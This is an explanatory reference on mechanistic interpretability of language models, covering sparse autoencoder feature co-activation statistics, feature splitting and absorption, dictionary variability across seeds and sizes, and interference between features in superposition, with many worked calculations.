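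Describing a model's average behaviour requires a manageable list of interactions that covers all prompts and a remainder that is small on average. Small fan-in could provide the list. Low order also helps if the description has to state what combinations of features do. Transfer matters little as long as the model keeps receiving text like the sample.

Predicting the effect of a change to the model is harder, because switching a feature on or off can create a state that no ordinary text produces. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to a model and to the version they use for their graphs. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction), and the differences grew over later layers. A list used to predict such effects has to hold for artificial states as well as for new text.

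Ruling out a rare harmful behaviour requires a limit on the remainder for every input, not just on average. Suppose a combination of features matters on one token in a million, and leaving it off the list changes the output by 10 nats on that token. This adds only 0.00001 nats to the average error, so a list with an average error of 0.01 nats could leave out 1,000 such combinations (calculation for this reference). The limit also has to hold for inputs that an attacker designs to activate features that never fired together in the sample. Sparse co-activation in ordinary text is little help against such an attacker.

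The purpose of the list also affects whether it should include interference weights. Olah and colleagues thought researchers studying alignment could probably ignore these weights, or at least that they matter less than real weights, but weren't fully convinced. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, someone who wants to protect a model against attack would have to include them.

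Researchers have obtained worst-case guarantees for very simple models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method, which turns an explanation of a model into a proof that the model's accuracy cannot fall below a certain level. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applied it to one-layer transformers without MLPs that pick the largest of several numbers, and found preliminary evidence that understanding the model better leads to shorter proofs. A key obstacle was that errors with no known structure build up, because a proof has to assume the worst about everything it leaves unexplained. The paper suggests that future work might estimate typical errors instead. That could make larger models manageable, but such an estimate can miss a rare behaviour for the same reason an average can.

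## Which features are active together in real text

Sparse co-activation is the easiest of the five assumptions to check, because researchers only need to run text through a model and count which features fire together. But the result depends on how much text they use and how they correct for features that fire very often.

### Counting pairs

For each token, a program lists the active features and adds 1 to the count of every pair on the list. It stores the results in a sparse matrix, which keeps only the counts above zero.

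Raw counts of how often two features are active together mostly reflect how common each feature is. Suppose that in a text of *N* tokens, feature *i* is active on *n*ᵢ tokens, feature *j* on *n*ⱼ, and both on *n*ᵢⱼ. Researchers compare these numbers in several ways.

- **Expected count:** *n*ᵢ × *n*ⱼ / *N*. This is how often the two would fire together if they were independent.
- **Jaccard similarity:** *n*ᵢⱼ / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ − *n*ᵢⱼ). Of the tokens where at least one feature fires, this is the share where both do.
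- **Pointwise mutual information (PMI):** log₂ of the observed count divided by the expected count. It is 0 at chance level, and each additional bit means the ratio has doubled.
- **Phi coefficient (φ):** the ordinary correlation between two variables that are either on or off, from −1 to 1.

The table applies them to four invented pairs in a text of one million tokens (calculations for this reference).

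| Pair | Observed | Expected | Jaccard | PMI | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, each active on half of all tokens, independent | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| One active on half of all tokens, one on 100 tokens and only alongside the first | 100 | 50 | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Two active on 100 tokens each, 50 of them shared | 50 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 12.3 | 0.50 |
| Two active on 10 tokens each, 1 of them shared | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 13.3 | 0.10 |

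Jaccard gives the same score to two unrelated common features as to two rare features that are closely linked. It also gives a score near zero to a pair in which a rare feature fires only when a common one does. PMI handles common features better, but it can't exceed 1 bit for any pair that includes a feature active on half of all tokens. It also ranks a single coincidence between two rare features above everything else. If all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features had an expected count of 0.0001, about 13,000 would fire together by chance and receive a score this high (calculation for this reference).

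A low Jaccard score is also hard to interpret when features are rare. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared features from two dictionaries and checked the scores against random sets of tokens the same size as each feature's real set. The random sets routinely scored below 0.1, the paper's cutoff for calling a feature new.

The counts also depend on the unit of text. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts features that appear in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter of a textbook, so its counts show which concepts the book discusses together. Two features can share a chapter without being active on the same token. Document-level counts can also be confusing, since *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that some pairs share documents mainly because they fire on the same token or on consecutive ones.

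### Clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom made an early attempt to find out how independent SAE latents are. They used seven dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents for layer 8 of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, and others for several layers of Google's Gemma-2-2b. For GPT-2 Small, they counted a latent as active only if its activity exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise, and their main sample had about 2 million tokens.

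They then drew a graph in which each latent is a point and each co-occurring pair is joined by a line, weighted by Jaccard similarity. Almost every latent was connected to another, mostly by weak lines. They removed the weakest lines, raising the cutoff until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents ended up isolated, and a small fraction formed clusters.

An "isolated" latent has no line above the cutoff, but it may still fire alongside hundreds of others. The cutoff varies between dictionaries because it depends on how high it must be to break up the largest group. In Gemma, many latents fired together on the special token that marks the start of a text, which pushed the cutoff very high until Clarke and colleagues excluded such tokens.

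The comparison with chance does not depend on the cutoff. Many pairs fired together much less often than they would if they were independent, and some fired together more often. As dictionaries grew, the co-occurrence rate fell, the clusters shrank, and fewer pairs exceeded the expected rate. Clarke and colleagues concluded that finer latents fire more independently.

Part of this decline would occur with more latents even if their independence did not change. The number of active latents levelled off at about 30 per token. If it were 30 at every size, going from 768 to 49,152 latents would by itself cut the average pair's rate of firing together by a factor of 4,096. At the largest size, an average independent pair would fire together only 0.8 times in the whole sample (calculations for this reference). The drop in pairs above the expected rate is better evidence of a change in independence,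 but it is hard to measure with counts this low.

One cluster in Gemma fires on the word "of" and includes latents for "one of", "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents fire together, the text usually has a phrase whose meaning falls between the two. The phrase is closer to "many of" if the "some of" latent is stronger, and closer to "almost all of" if the "all of" latent is stronger. Someone who knew what each latent represents on its own could have guessed this.

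A cluster for days of the week in GPT-2 Small has one latent for each day and an eighth that looks like a second latent for Tuesday when inspected alone. When the eighth is active with another day's latent, it marks a day that has no space before it in the text, a role that describing each latent separately would miss.

Other clusters seem to reflect ambiguity. GPT-2 Small has separate latents for "how" in a question ("how did you guys meet?") and "how" expressing degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Several of them fire together on phrases such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture might measure the model's uncertainty about the meaning. They expect that in a larger dictionary, a new latent could replace a combination like "many of", while an ambiguous word may still need several latents at once.

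Clarke and colleagues found these examples by looking through clusters for interpretable ones, and did not test whether the combinations affect the model's output. They thought most latents could be understood individually, even inside clusters.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used far more text, scanning all 209 million pairs of latents in a dictionary of 20,480 for GPT-2 large over 35 million tokens. The average absolute value of φ was about 0.0023. This average doesn't show whether most pairs are independent or fire together less often than chance, because φ stays close to zero in both cases when latents are rare. Two latents of average frequency in this dictionary should fire together about 340 times by chance, but if they never did, φ would still be only −0.003 (calculation for this reference).

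How a dictionary is trained also affects the result. Levinson penalised latents whose directions were easy to rebuild from a small set of shared parts. The best setting lowered average φ by 7.5% but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%, and the strongest penalty raised φ. Some co-activation therefore comes from the dictionary and may be weak evidence about the model.

### A few pairs account for most co-activations

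Averages are a poor guide to pair counts because a few pairs occur extremely often. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary on an MLP's input and another on its output, and encouraged each output latent to depend on few input latents. Each dictionary allows exactly 32 active latents per token, so a token has at most 1,024 active input-output pairs.

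For each pair, they counted how often a small change in the input latent would change the output latent. They set this effect to zero unless both latents were active, so the count is close to a count of co-activations. They used 10,000 documents from a web corpus and included only pairs that occurred at least once.

| Model | Possible pairs | Median count | Mean count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
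| Pythia-70m | 1.1 billion | 3 | 179 | 5,850 |
| Pythia-160m | 2.4 billion | 2 | 63 | 2,290 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.3 billion | 6 | 119 | 2,150 |

At least half the feature pairs in Pythia-70m occurred three times or fewer, and the less frequent half accounted for under 1% of occurrences. If every pair were equally likely, the counts would cluster around 179, with a standard deviation of about 13. These figures were calculated for this reference.

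These figures also allow a rough test of sparse co-activation. The test assumes that the 10,000 documents contain 4 million tokens, a guess based on the typical length of such documents. Dividing the total number of active pairs by the mean count gives the number of different pairs that occurred, which is between 0.8% and 2.7% of the possible pairs in the three models. If the latents were independent and all fired equally often, between 61% and 98% would have occurred. An average input latent fired with roughly 500 to 1,300 different output latents (calculations for this reference).

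That average is near the limit of 1,000 in the earlier example, but latents that are active on many tokens have far more partners. More text would also add partners. The figures don't show whether latents avoid each other or are simply rare, because very unequal firing rates alone would produce a similar concentration.

A small share of the pairs could still describe most typical co-activations. The pairs seen only once or twice are difficult because there are millions of them, and they include both coincidences and real but rare combinations.

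### Shared structure and shared subjects

Features can fire together for different reasons, and one is that they share a subject. Suppose legal text makes up 1% of a corpus, and features for "plaintiff" and "statute" are each active on 10% of legal tokens, independently of each other, and on almost no other tokens. In a million tokens, each fires about 1,000 times and they fire together about 100 times. If they were independent across the whole corpus, they would fire together about once (calculation for this reference). The hundredfold difference comes only from their shared subject.

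Other features fire together because the dictionary uses several of them to represent one thing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts that vary along a range, such as temperature, colour or the day of the week. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, such concepts lie along curves or surfaces called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a circle. When the researchers moved the model's activations along a manifold, its answers changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

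A dictionary can represent a manifold in three ways, and each produces a different pattern of co-activation. In the first, a small fixed group of features represents the whole manifold and fires together on every point. In the second, each feature covers a separate part, so the features hardly ever fire together even though they belong to one structure. The third mixes the two, with overlapping groups of features covering different parts. Bhalla and colleagues found mostly the third pattern in Llama, with each manifold spread over many more features than it needs.

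So co-activation is not a reliable test for shared structure. Clarke and colleagues had seen signs of this in their clusters. In Gemma, latents for the number words "two" to "ten" formed a cluster that left out "one". In GPT-2 Small, a cluster for the months had no latent for May, although the dictionary contained one.

To separate structure from subject matter, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each feature has a value *s*ᵢ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and the probability of a whole pattern of activity is

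*p*(**s**) ∝ exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The value *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* fires. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together once all the other features are taken into account, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A feature that is active almost everywhere gets a large *h* and weak couplings, so it no longer dominates the results.

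In the legal example, a third feature that fires throughout legal text would explain why the "plaintiff" and "statute" features co-occur, and the coupling between them would fall to about zero. If the dictionary had no such feature, their shared subject would look like a direct link between them.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when the other does) separated the three groups best. The correlation between the features' activity levels failed to separate them, and so did the similarity between their directions, even though *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that latents with similar directions tend to fire together more, as measured by φ.

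Besides this small test with nine features, Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a whole dictionary for Llama. They found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They still consider such grouping unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things. It also takes a lot of computation for large dictionaries, since even theirs, with 32,768 features, has 537 million possible couplings (calculation for this reference). The model includes only pairs, so it can't represent three features that fire together more often than their pairwise couplings predict.

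High co-activation can also mean that two features are near-duplicates. In a dictionary for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found about 1,700 features whose Jaccard similarity with their closest relative exceeded 0.5. The paper calls them potentially redundant, but notes that copies are hard to tell from features that are merely very similar.

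Concepts that always appear together may never become separate features. In experiments with artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) recovered the original features clearly only when their co-occurrence stayed below a threshold. The strongest co-occurrences in a text could therefore be missing from any count of feature pairs.

### Pairs that never fire together

The sparse co-activation assumption is most useful if pairs that don't appear in a sample are impossible or negligible. But a sample may be too small to show a pair that occurs at the rate expected by chance. Suppose a researcher runs 150 million tokens through the CLT with 10 million features and an L0 of 88. If features fire independently and equally often, each pair is expected to appear about 0.01 times, so 99% of pairs would never appear even though nothing prevents them from firing together.

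The table shows the same calculation for two of the studies above and for Levinson's second scan, on Gemma 2 9B. The last column covers two features that are each active a tenth as often as average (calculations for this reference).

| Dictionary | Tokens | Expected count, average pair | Chance of never seeing an average pair | Chance of never seeing a rarer pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, 20,480 latents | 35 million | 342 | Almost 0% | 3% |
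| Gemma 2 9B, 65,536 latents | 5 million | 12 | 0.001% | 89% |
| GPT-2 Small, 49,152 latents | 2 million | 0.8 | 47% | 99% |
| 18-layer model, 10 million features | 150 million | 0.01 | 99% | 99.99% |

The absence of co-occurrence is informative for most pairs only in the first row. Levinson calls the Gemma scan underpowered, even though its average pair has an expected count of 12. One reason may be that many latents are much rarer than average.

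More text would help, but a researcher would need about 39 billion tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing an average independent pair at least once in the 10-million-feature dictionary. Testing all 50 trillion pairs would take even more text, because some independent pairs would be missing by chance. To keep the chance of even one false claim of exclusion at 5%, the expected count for a pair would have to be about 35, which takes roughly 450 billion tokens. For two features a tenth as common as the average, both token counts are 100 times larger (calculations for this reference).

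If two features never fire together in 150 million independent tokens, they probably fire together less than once per 50 million tokens, with 95% confidence. At a rate just under that upper limit, they would still fire together about 20,000 times in a trillion tokens (calculated for this report). Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real limit is higher.

Even when two features reliably never fire together, there are several possible causes. They may cover different parts of one manifold, or one may suppress the other, in which case the virtual weight between them can be strong. The method of counting can also hide a pair. Clarke and colleagues ignored weak activity in GPT-2 Small, and a dictionary that keeps only the 32 strongest latents on each token drops the thirty-third even if it would otherwise have fired. Or perhaps nobody has written a text that would activate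 both features, which a researcher can test by trying to write one. If both fire, the pair is possible, but if they don't, some other text might still activate both.

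## How finer dictionaries change the count

Every count of interactions depends on what the dictionary treats as one feature, and this can change with the dictionary's size, which researchers choose. Besides adding entries, a larger dictionary can represent a combination of features as a single feature, which removes a pair from the count. It can also split one feature into many, which adds connections even though the model hasn't changed.

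### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work at Anthropic. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three: one fired on the letters, one on the digits and one on stretches that encode ordinary text.

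Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each feature fired on only some of them. Features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew.

Absorption happens when a narrow feature replaces a general feature on some of the inputs the general feature would otherwise cover. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Since "lion" always starts with L, its feature can also supply the first-letter information, and the general feature can stay off. Activating one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, but the general feature now represents words that start with L except "lion".

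*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. It detected splitting by training classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from only *k* latents, then checking whether one more latent made a sharp difference. Adding a second latent made a sharp difference for L but little for N. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

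Absorption also distorts co-activation counts. The "lion" feature and the "starts with L" feature never fire together, so they appear mutually exclusive, even though "lion" implies "starts with L". A list of what the first letter affects would have to include connections from "lion" and every other feature that has absorbed part of "starts with L".

### Turning interactions into features

Suppose a model represents objects that have a colour and a shape, with *m* possible values for each. A dictionary could have one feature per colour and one per shape, 2*m* in total. If the model's behaviour depends on the particular combination, all *m*² colour-shape pairs matter. A second dictionary, with one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", needs *m*² features but leaves no pairs to consider. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes, which take six features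 in the first dictionary and nine in the second.

| Values per attribute | Separate features | Pairs that matter | Combined features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,477 | 10,954 | 30 million | 30 million |

The last row shows the limit of this approach. Two attributes with about 5,500 values each would fill a dictionary as large as Haiku's, as would three with about 310 each or four with 74 each (calculations for this reference).

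Whether combined features make the model easier to understand depends on how it uses the attributes. If colour and shape contribute separately to some output, 2*m* weights describe their effect. A dictionary of combined features has *m*² weights, each the sum of a colour's contribution and a shape's. With 100 values per attribute, that's 10,000 weights where 200 would do. If every combination has its own effect instead, any description needs *m*² numbers, with or without combined features. But with combined features, someone reading through the features one at a time would come across each combination.

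The "lookup" features that Haiku uses for addition, such as the one for a final 6 and a final 9, are a real example. If order doesn't matter, there are 55 pairs of final digits. With only the ten digit features, someone would have to work out what each of the 55 pairs does. With a lookup feature for every pair, the dictionary has 55 more features, but their contributions to the final digit of the answer simply add up. An answer ending in 5 would get input from five of them: 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 (calculation for this reference, assuming one lookup feature per pair).

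Ameisen and colleagues found that features promoting numbers that end in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. When they reversed the activity of the "6 + 9" features, Haiku's answers to 36 + 59 spread over a range of 5, so the model uses them. But researchers can mislabel a combination even when it has its own entry in the dictionary. Judging by the text where it fired, the team at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

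### Combinations that come from training

Haiku needs its lookup features because no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. But a dictionary can also contain combined features just because they lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and each has an activity of 1, for a total of 2. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal reproduces the same activation with an activity of about 1.41. That lowers the penalty by 29%, whether or not the model uses the combination (calculation for this reference).

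Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using data whose true features they knew. They trained a small network with two hidden dimensions on four features, split into two sets of two. Each input contained one feature from each set, so there were four possible pairs. Autoencoders trained on the network's hidden activations mostly learned the pairs instead of the individual features. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the sparsity penalty didn't reliably fix this, and neither did adding a penalty on similar directions.

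No feature ever appeared alone in this data, so pairs may have been its natural description. The researchers therefore tried a version in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. The autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not consistently.

This experiment may exaggerate the problem. With two values per set, there are as many pairs as features, so an autoencoder can learn the pairs without extra latents. In larger sets, the pairs outnumber the features and each pair is rarer. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features there, but hadn't tested this.

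Some evidence of composition in real models comes from Leask and colleagues, who trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild the directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2 Small. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. The same concept is therefore one entry in the large dictionary and a combination of several in the small one. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these latents are more than combinations of a few common parts.

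Breaking up every composed latent isn't necessarily right either. Levinson's training method penalises latents that are easy to break down, but Levinson still thinks it may be worth having a separate latent for Einstein.

### Near-copies multiply connections

Splitting can also make the count much larger. Suppose one feature activates another through a single connection, and a larger dictionary splits each feature into *s* near-copies. Every copy of the first can then connect to every copy of the second, so the same mechanism can count as *s*² connections.

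In the earlier example, 30 million features with a fan-in of 100 had 3 × 10⁹ connections. If each feature split into ten copies, there would be 300 million features with a fan-in of 1,000, and 3 × 10¹¹ connections (calculation for this reference). The small fan-in assumption with a limit of 100 would hold for the first dictionary but not the second, although both describe the same model.

The number of active pairs on a token stays the same if the copies fire on different texts, because only one is active at a time, but grows by a factor of about *s*² if they all fire together. Published dictionaries seem closer to the first case, which fits the fall in co-occurrence that Clarke and colleagues saw as dictionaries grew. In the GPT-2 Small dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied, L0 rose only from 35 in the smallest (768 latents) to 44 in the largest (98,304 latents). The number of active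 pairs on a token grew by a factor of about 1.6, while the number of possible pairs grew about 16,400-fold (calculation for this reference).

### Features with several dimensions

Some features don't lie along a single direction. In Llama, for example, the days of the week form a circle. If only one latent can be active at a time, a dictionary needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep the error within 10% of the circle's radius, and 315 to keep it within 1%. If two latents can be active at once, three directions are enough to reproduce every point exactly (calculations for this reference).

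Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a general version of this result. Take a feature that fills *d* dimensions and has activations of size *t*. If at most *k* latents can be active for it at once, with *k* less than *d*, the number of directions needed to keep the error below ε is at least

*C* × (*t*/ε)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

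where *C* does not depend on ε. With one active latent, making the error ten times smaller multiplies this minimum by 10 for a two-dimensional feature, by 100 for a three-dimensional one and by 10,000 for a five-dimensional one. Allowing two active latents reduces the last factor to about 32 (calculations for this reference). Once *k* reaches *d*, the growth stops, and *d* perpendicular directions are enough if activities can be negative. The formula shows how fast the number grows but doesn't predict it for a real feature, because the value of *C* is unknown.

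A dictionary could avoid this by using the *d* perpendicular directions together, but, as with the blue square, the usual penalty is higher for several active latents than for one that points the right way. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that moving a spare latent to a new direction within the feature's space can lower the training loss. They argue that the number of nearly parallel latents favoured by the objective grows as (*t*/λ)^(*d* − 1), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

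That argument considers one feature at a time and assumes there are latents to spare. In a real dictionary, each extra latent used to cover a circle is unavailable for other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) fitted a circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents and found that this tiling reduced the loss only slightly. The paper still warns that dictionaries may tile manifolds at the expense of rarer features. The overlapping groups that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama also suggest that real dictionaries don't usually use one latent at a time.

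Tiling has the same effect on the count as near-copies. If a model maps one circle to another and the dictionary uses 32 latents for each, there could be 1,024 connections between the latents, but if the map is linear, a matrix of four numbers describes it (calculation for this reference).

Dalili and Mahdavi propose giving each latent a block of several directions, so that one latent can represent a whole circle. They found that average absorption on first-letter features in GPT-2 fell from 37.2% with a standard dictionary to 6.6% with theirs. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 24.0% to 18.3%. Blocks shorten the list of latents, but each one takes more work to understand because a reader has to know what different positions within the block mean.

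### One model, many dictionaries

Even two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

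Dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents for Pythia-160M, with 32,000 latents each, but only 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one dictionary. The unmatched latents weren't all noise, since one had a clear explanation as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

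The overlap is smaller for combinations than for single latents, because every latent in a combination has to be shared. If 30% of latents are shared, only about 9% of possible pairs and 3% of triples exist in both dictionaries. If 42% are shared, about 18% of pairs and 7% of triples do (calculations for this reference). The other interactions may still be real, because the second dictionary may describe the same mechanism with different latents, but a list made from the first dictionary would not show which latents those are.

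The overlap between SAEs depends heavily on how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity than in those that keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries trained with that penalty, reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so scaling up alone seems unlikely to produce a single agreed list of features.

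Enlarging a dictionary adds new latents as well as splitting existing ones. Leask and colleagues tested this by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 (about 43%) had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these responded to "make sure". Other latents were narrower versions of latents in the smaller dictionary, and some resembled several of those at once. So a count for one dictionary size can't be converted into a count for another with a fixed splitting factor.

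An interaction count depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Changing the dictionary's size, seed or training penalty can change the count for the same model. In GPT-2 large, for example, a dictionary trained with Levinson's penalty had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", while an ordinary dictionary of the same size and L0 had one latent for both.

Some totals may still be reproducible. Levinson trained four ordinary dictionaries independently, and their average absolute values of φ varied by only about 0.5%. Researchers who follow the same procedure might therefore agree on how much co-activation there is without agreeing on which latents are involved.

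### Counting groups instead

If near-copies inflate the count, one solution is to group similar features and count the groups. Ameisen and colleagues do this by hand and call each group a "supernode". When their small 18-layer model produced the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three features promoted the same later features, so the researchers treated them as a unit.

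The weight between two supernodes is an average, over the target features, of the total input each receives from the source group. Features that get a larger share of their input from outside their own group count more in the average. This replaces the *s*² connections between two groups of *s* features with one. If groups of ten covered all of Haiku's 30 million features, there would be 3 million groups and 4.5 trillion pairs of groups, a hundredth of the number of feature pairs (calculation for this reference).

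Grouping gives a steadier picture of a single prompt, but the three "Digital" features belong together only because the task depends on the first letter. A prompt about digital technology might require different groups. Ameisen and colleagues describe their grouping as somewhat subjective, and no automated method they tried could produce all the groups they needed. They also found it hard to study a mechanism across prompts, because different members of a group may be active each time. A count for the whole model would need a fixed rule for grouping latents.

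*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is hard to choose a rule for when two latents count as the same feature. It compares latents by direction, by when they fire, and by how the model's output changes when they are removed. These measures can disagree completely. Even in dictionaries that reconstruct the activations perfectly, two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together.

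If two "during" features have the same direction but fire on different prompts, their similarity by direction is 1, so a rule based on direction would merge them. Their similarity is 0 by firing pattern and also by effect on the output. The output measure gives 0 even if both features promote "during" equally strongly, because it compares their effects on the same input, and one of the two is always inactive. Merging them makes sense for counting ways to produce the word, but it would hide a difference from someone who wants to know which contexts lead to it.

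Suvorikova and colleagues also propose an alternative to matching latents one to one. They weight each latent by its average squared activity, then use optimal transport to distribute that weight across latents in the other dictionary in the way that maximizes overall similarity. If a latent splits into four equal parts, each part has a firing similarity of only 0.5 with the original, so a cutoff of 0.7 would miss all four (calculation for this reference). The transport method assigns a quarter of the original's weight to each part. In a simple model of absorption, it also recovers the share of the general feature's squared activity that the narrow feature has taken over. Both results apply to small, isolated groups of latents. In a full dictionary, some weight may go to unrelated latents, and researchers still have to choose a similarity measure first.

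## Interference between features that share dimensions

Even in a perfect dictionary, almost every pair of features would probably have some virtual weight between them, because there are far more features than dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Meta's Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Many of the tokens' directions must therefore overlap.

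### How much two features overlap

The simplest case is two directions of length 1, chosen at random in *d* dimensions. Their overlap is their inner product, which is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they are identical. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's *d* coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because the direction is random, so each averages 1/*d*. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√*d*, and it is as likely to be negative as positive.

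Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of 1/64, or about 0.016. If 30 million features, as many as in Haiku's largest dictionary, have random directions in this space, the largest overlap among their 450 trillion pairs should be about 0.13, or eight times the typical one (calculation for this reference).

A network can arrange its features more carefully than chance would, but that hardly reduces the total. Imagine a table with *n* rows and *n* columns that lists the overlap of every feature with every other, and has 1s on the diagonal. Every entry comes from vectors with only *d* coordinates, so at most *d* rows of the table are independent. This means the squares of all the entries add up to at least *n*²/*d*. Subtracting the diagonal gives the smallest possible average squared overlap between different features:

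(*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))

For 30 million features in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is almost exactly 1/*d*, the same as for random directions. It also holds if the model writes each feature in one direction and reads it in another, as long as each reading returns the feature's full value (calculations for this reference).

Training can change which pairs of features overlap. In principle, only about one pair in 4,096 has to overlap, but the features would then lie along 4,096 lines, with more than 7,000 on each (calculation for this reference). A more useful arrangement puts the strongest overlaps between features that are never active together. Olah and colleagues trained a small network on two groups of 100 features, where an input could contain features from one group or the other but never both. Overlaps between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large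 and negative. These overlaps would never show up on ordinary inputs, because features from the two groups don't occur together.

### How small effects add up

A single overlap of 0.016 may not matter, but many features are active at once. If 235 features are active at strength 1 and their directions are random, they add noise of about √235/64, or 0.24, to the reading of any other feature.

The same square-root rule applies to any large collection of small effects with random signs. Suppose each of the roughly 27,500 active pairs on a typical Haiku token changes the logit of some next token by only 0.001, so any reasonable cutoff would exclude them all. Their total effect depends on their signs (calculations for this reference).

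| Signs of the 27,500 effects | Typical size of the total |
|---|---|
| Random and independent | 0.17 |
| 51% positive and 49% negative | 0.55 |
| Random, but the same within each group of 100 | 1.7 |
| All the same | 27.5 |

A change of 0.17 multiplies the token's odds by about 1.2, while a change of 27.5 multiplies them by nearly 900 billion. Even a slight imbalance between positive and negative effects adds more than the random part does.

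The assumption that the remainder is negligible therefore depends on the signs of the omitted effects as well as their sizes. Treating the signs as random may be a fair approximation for unrelated features in ordinary text, but it is a poor one for near-copies of the same feature, which tend to have effects in the same direction, and for inputs designed to give the effects the same sign.

### How many features one layer can hold

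With 30 million features, noise of 0.24 against a signal of 1 causes many misreadings. If a feature counts as active when its reading exceeds 0.5, about 550,000 inactive features would be counted as active. Even with a threshold of 1, about 450 would be (calculations for this reference). To keep such errors rare, the model needs more dimensions, fewer features or fewer of them active at once.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how these quantities limit each other. They distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a single inner product can also recover each feature's value, which is roughly what a neuron in the next layer can compute.

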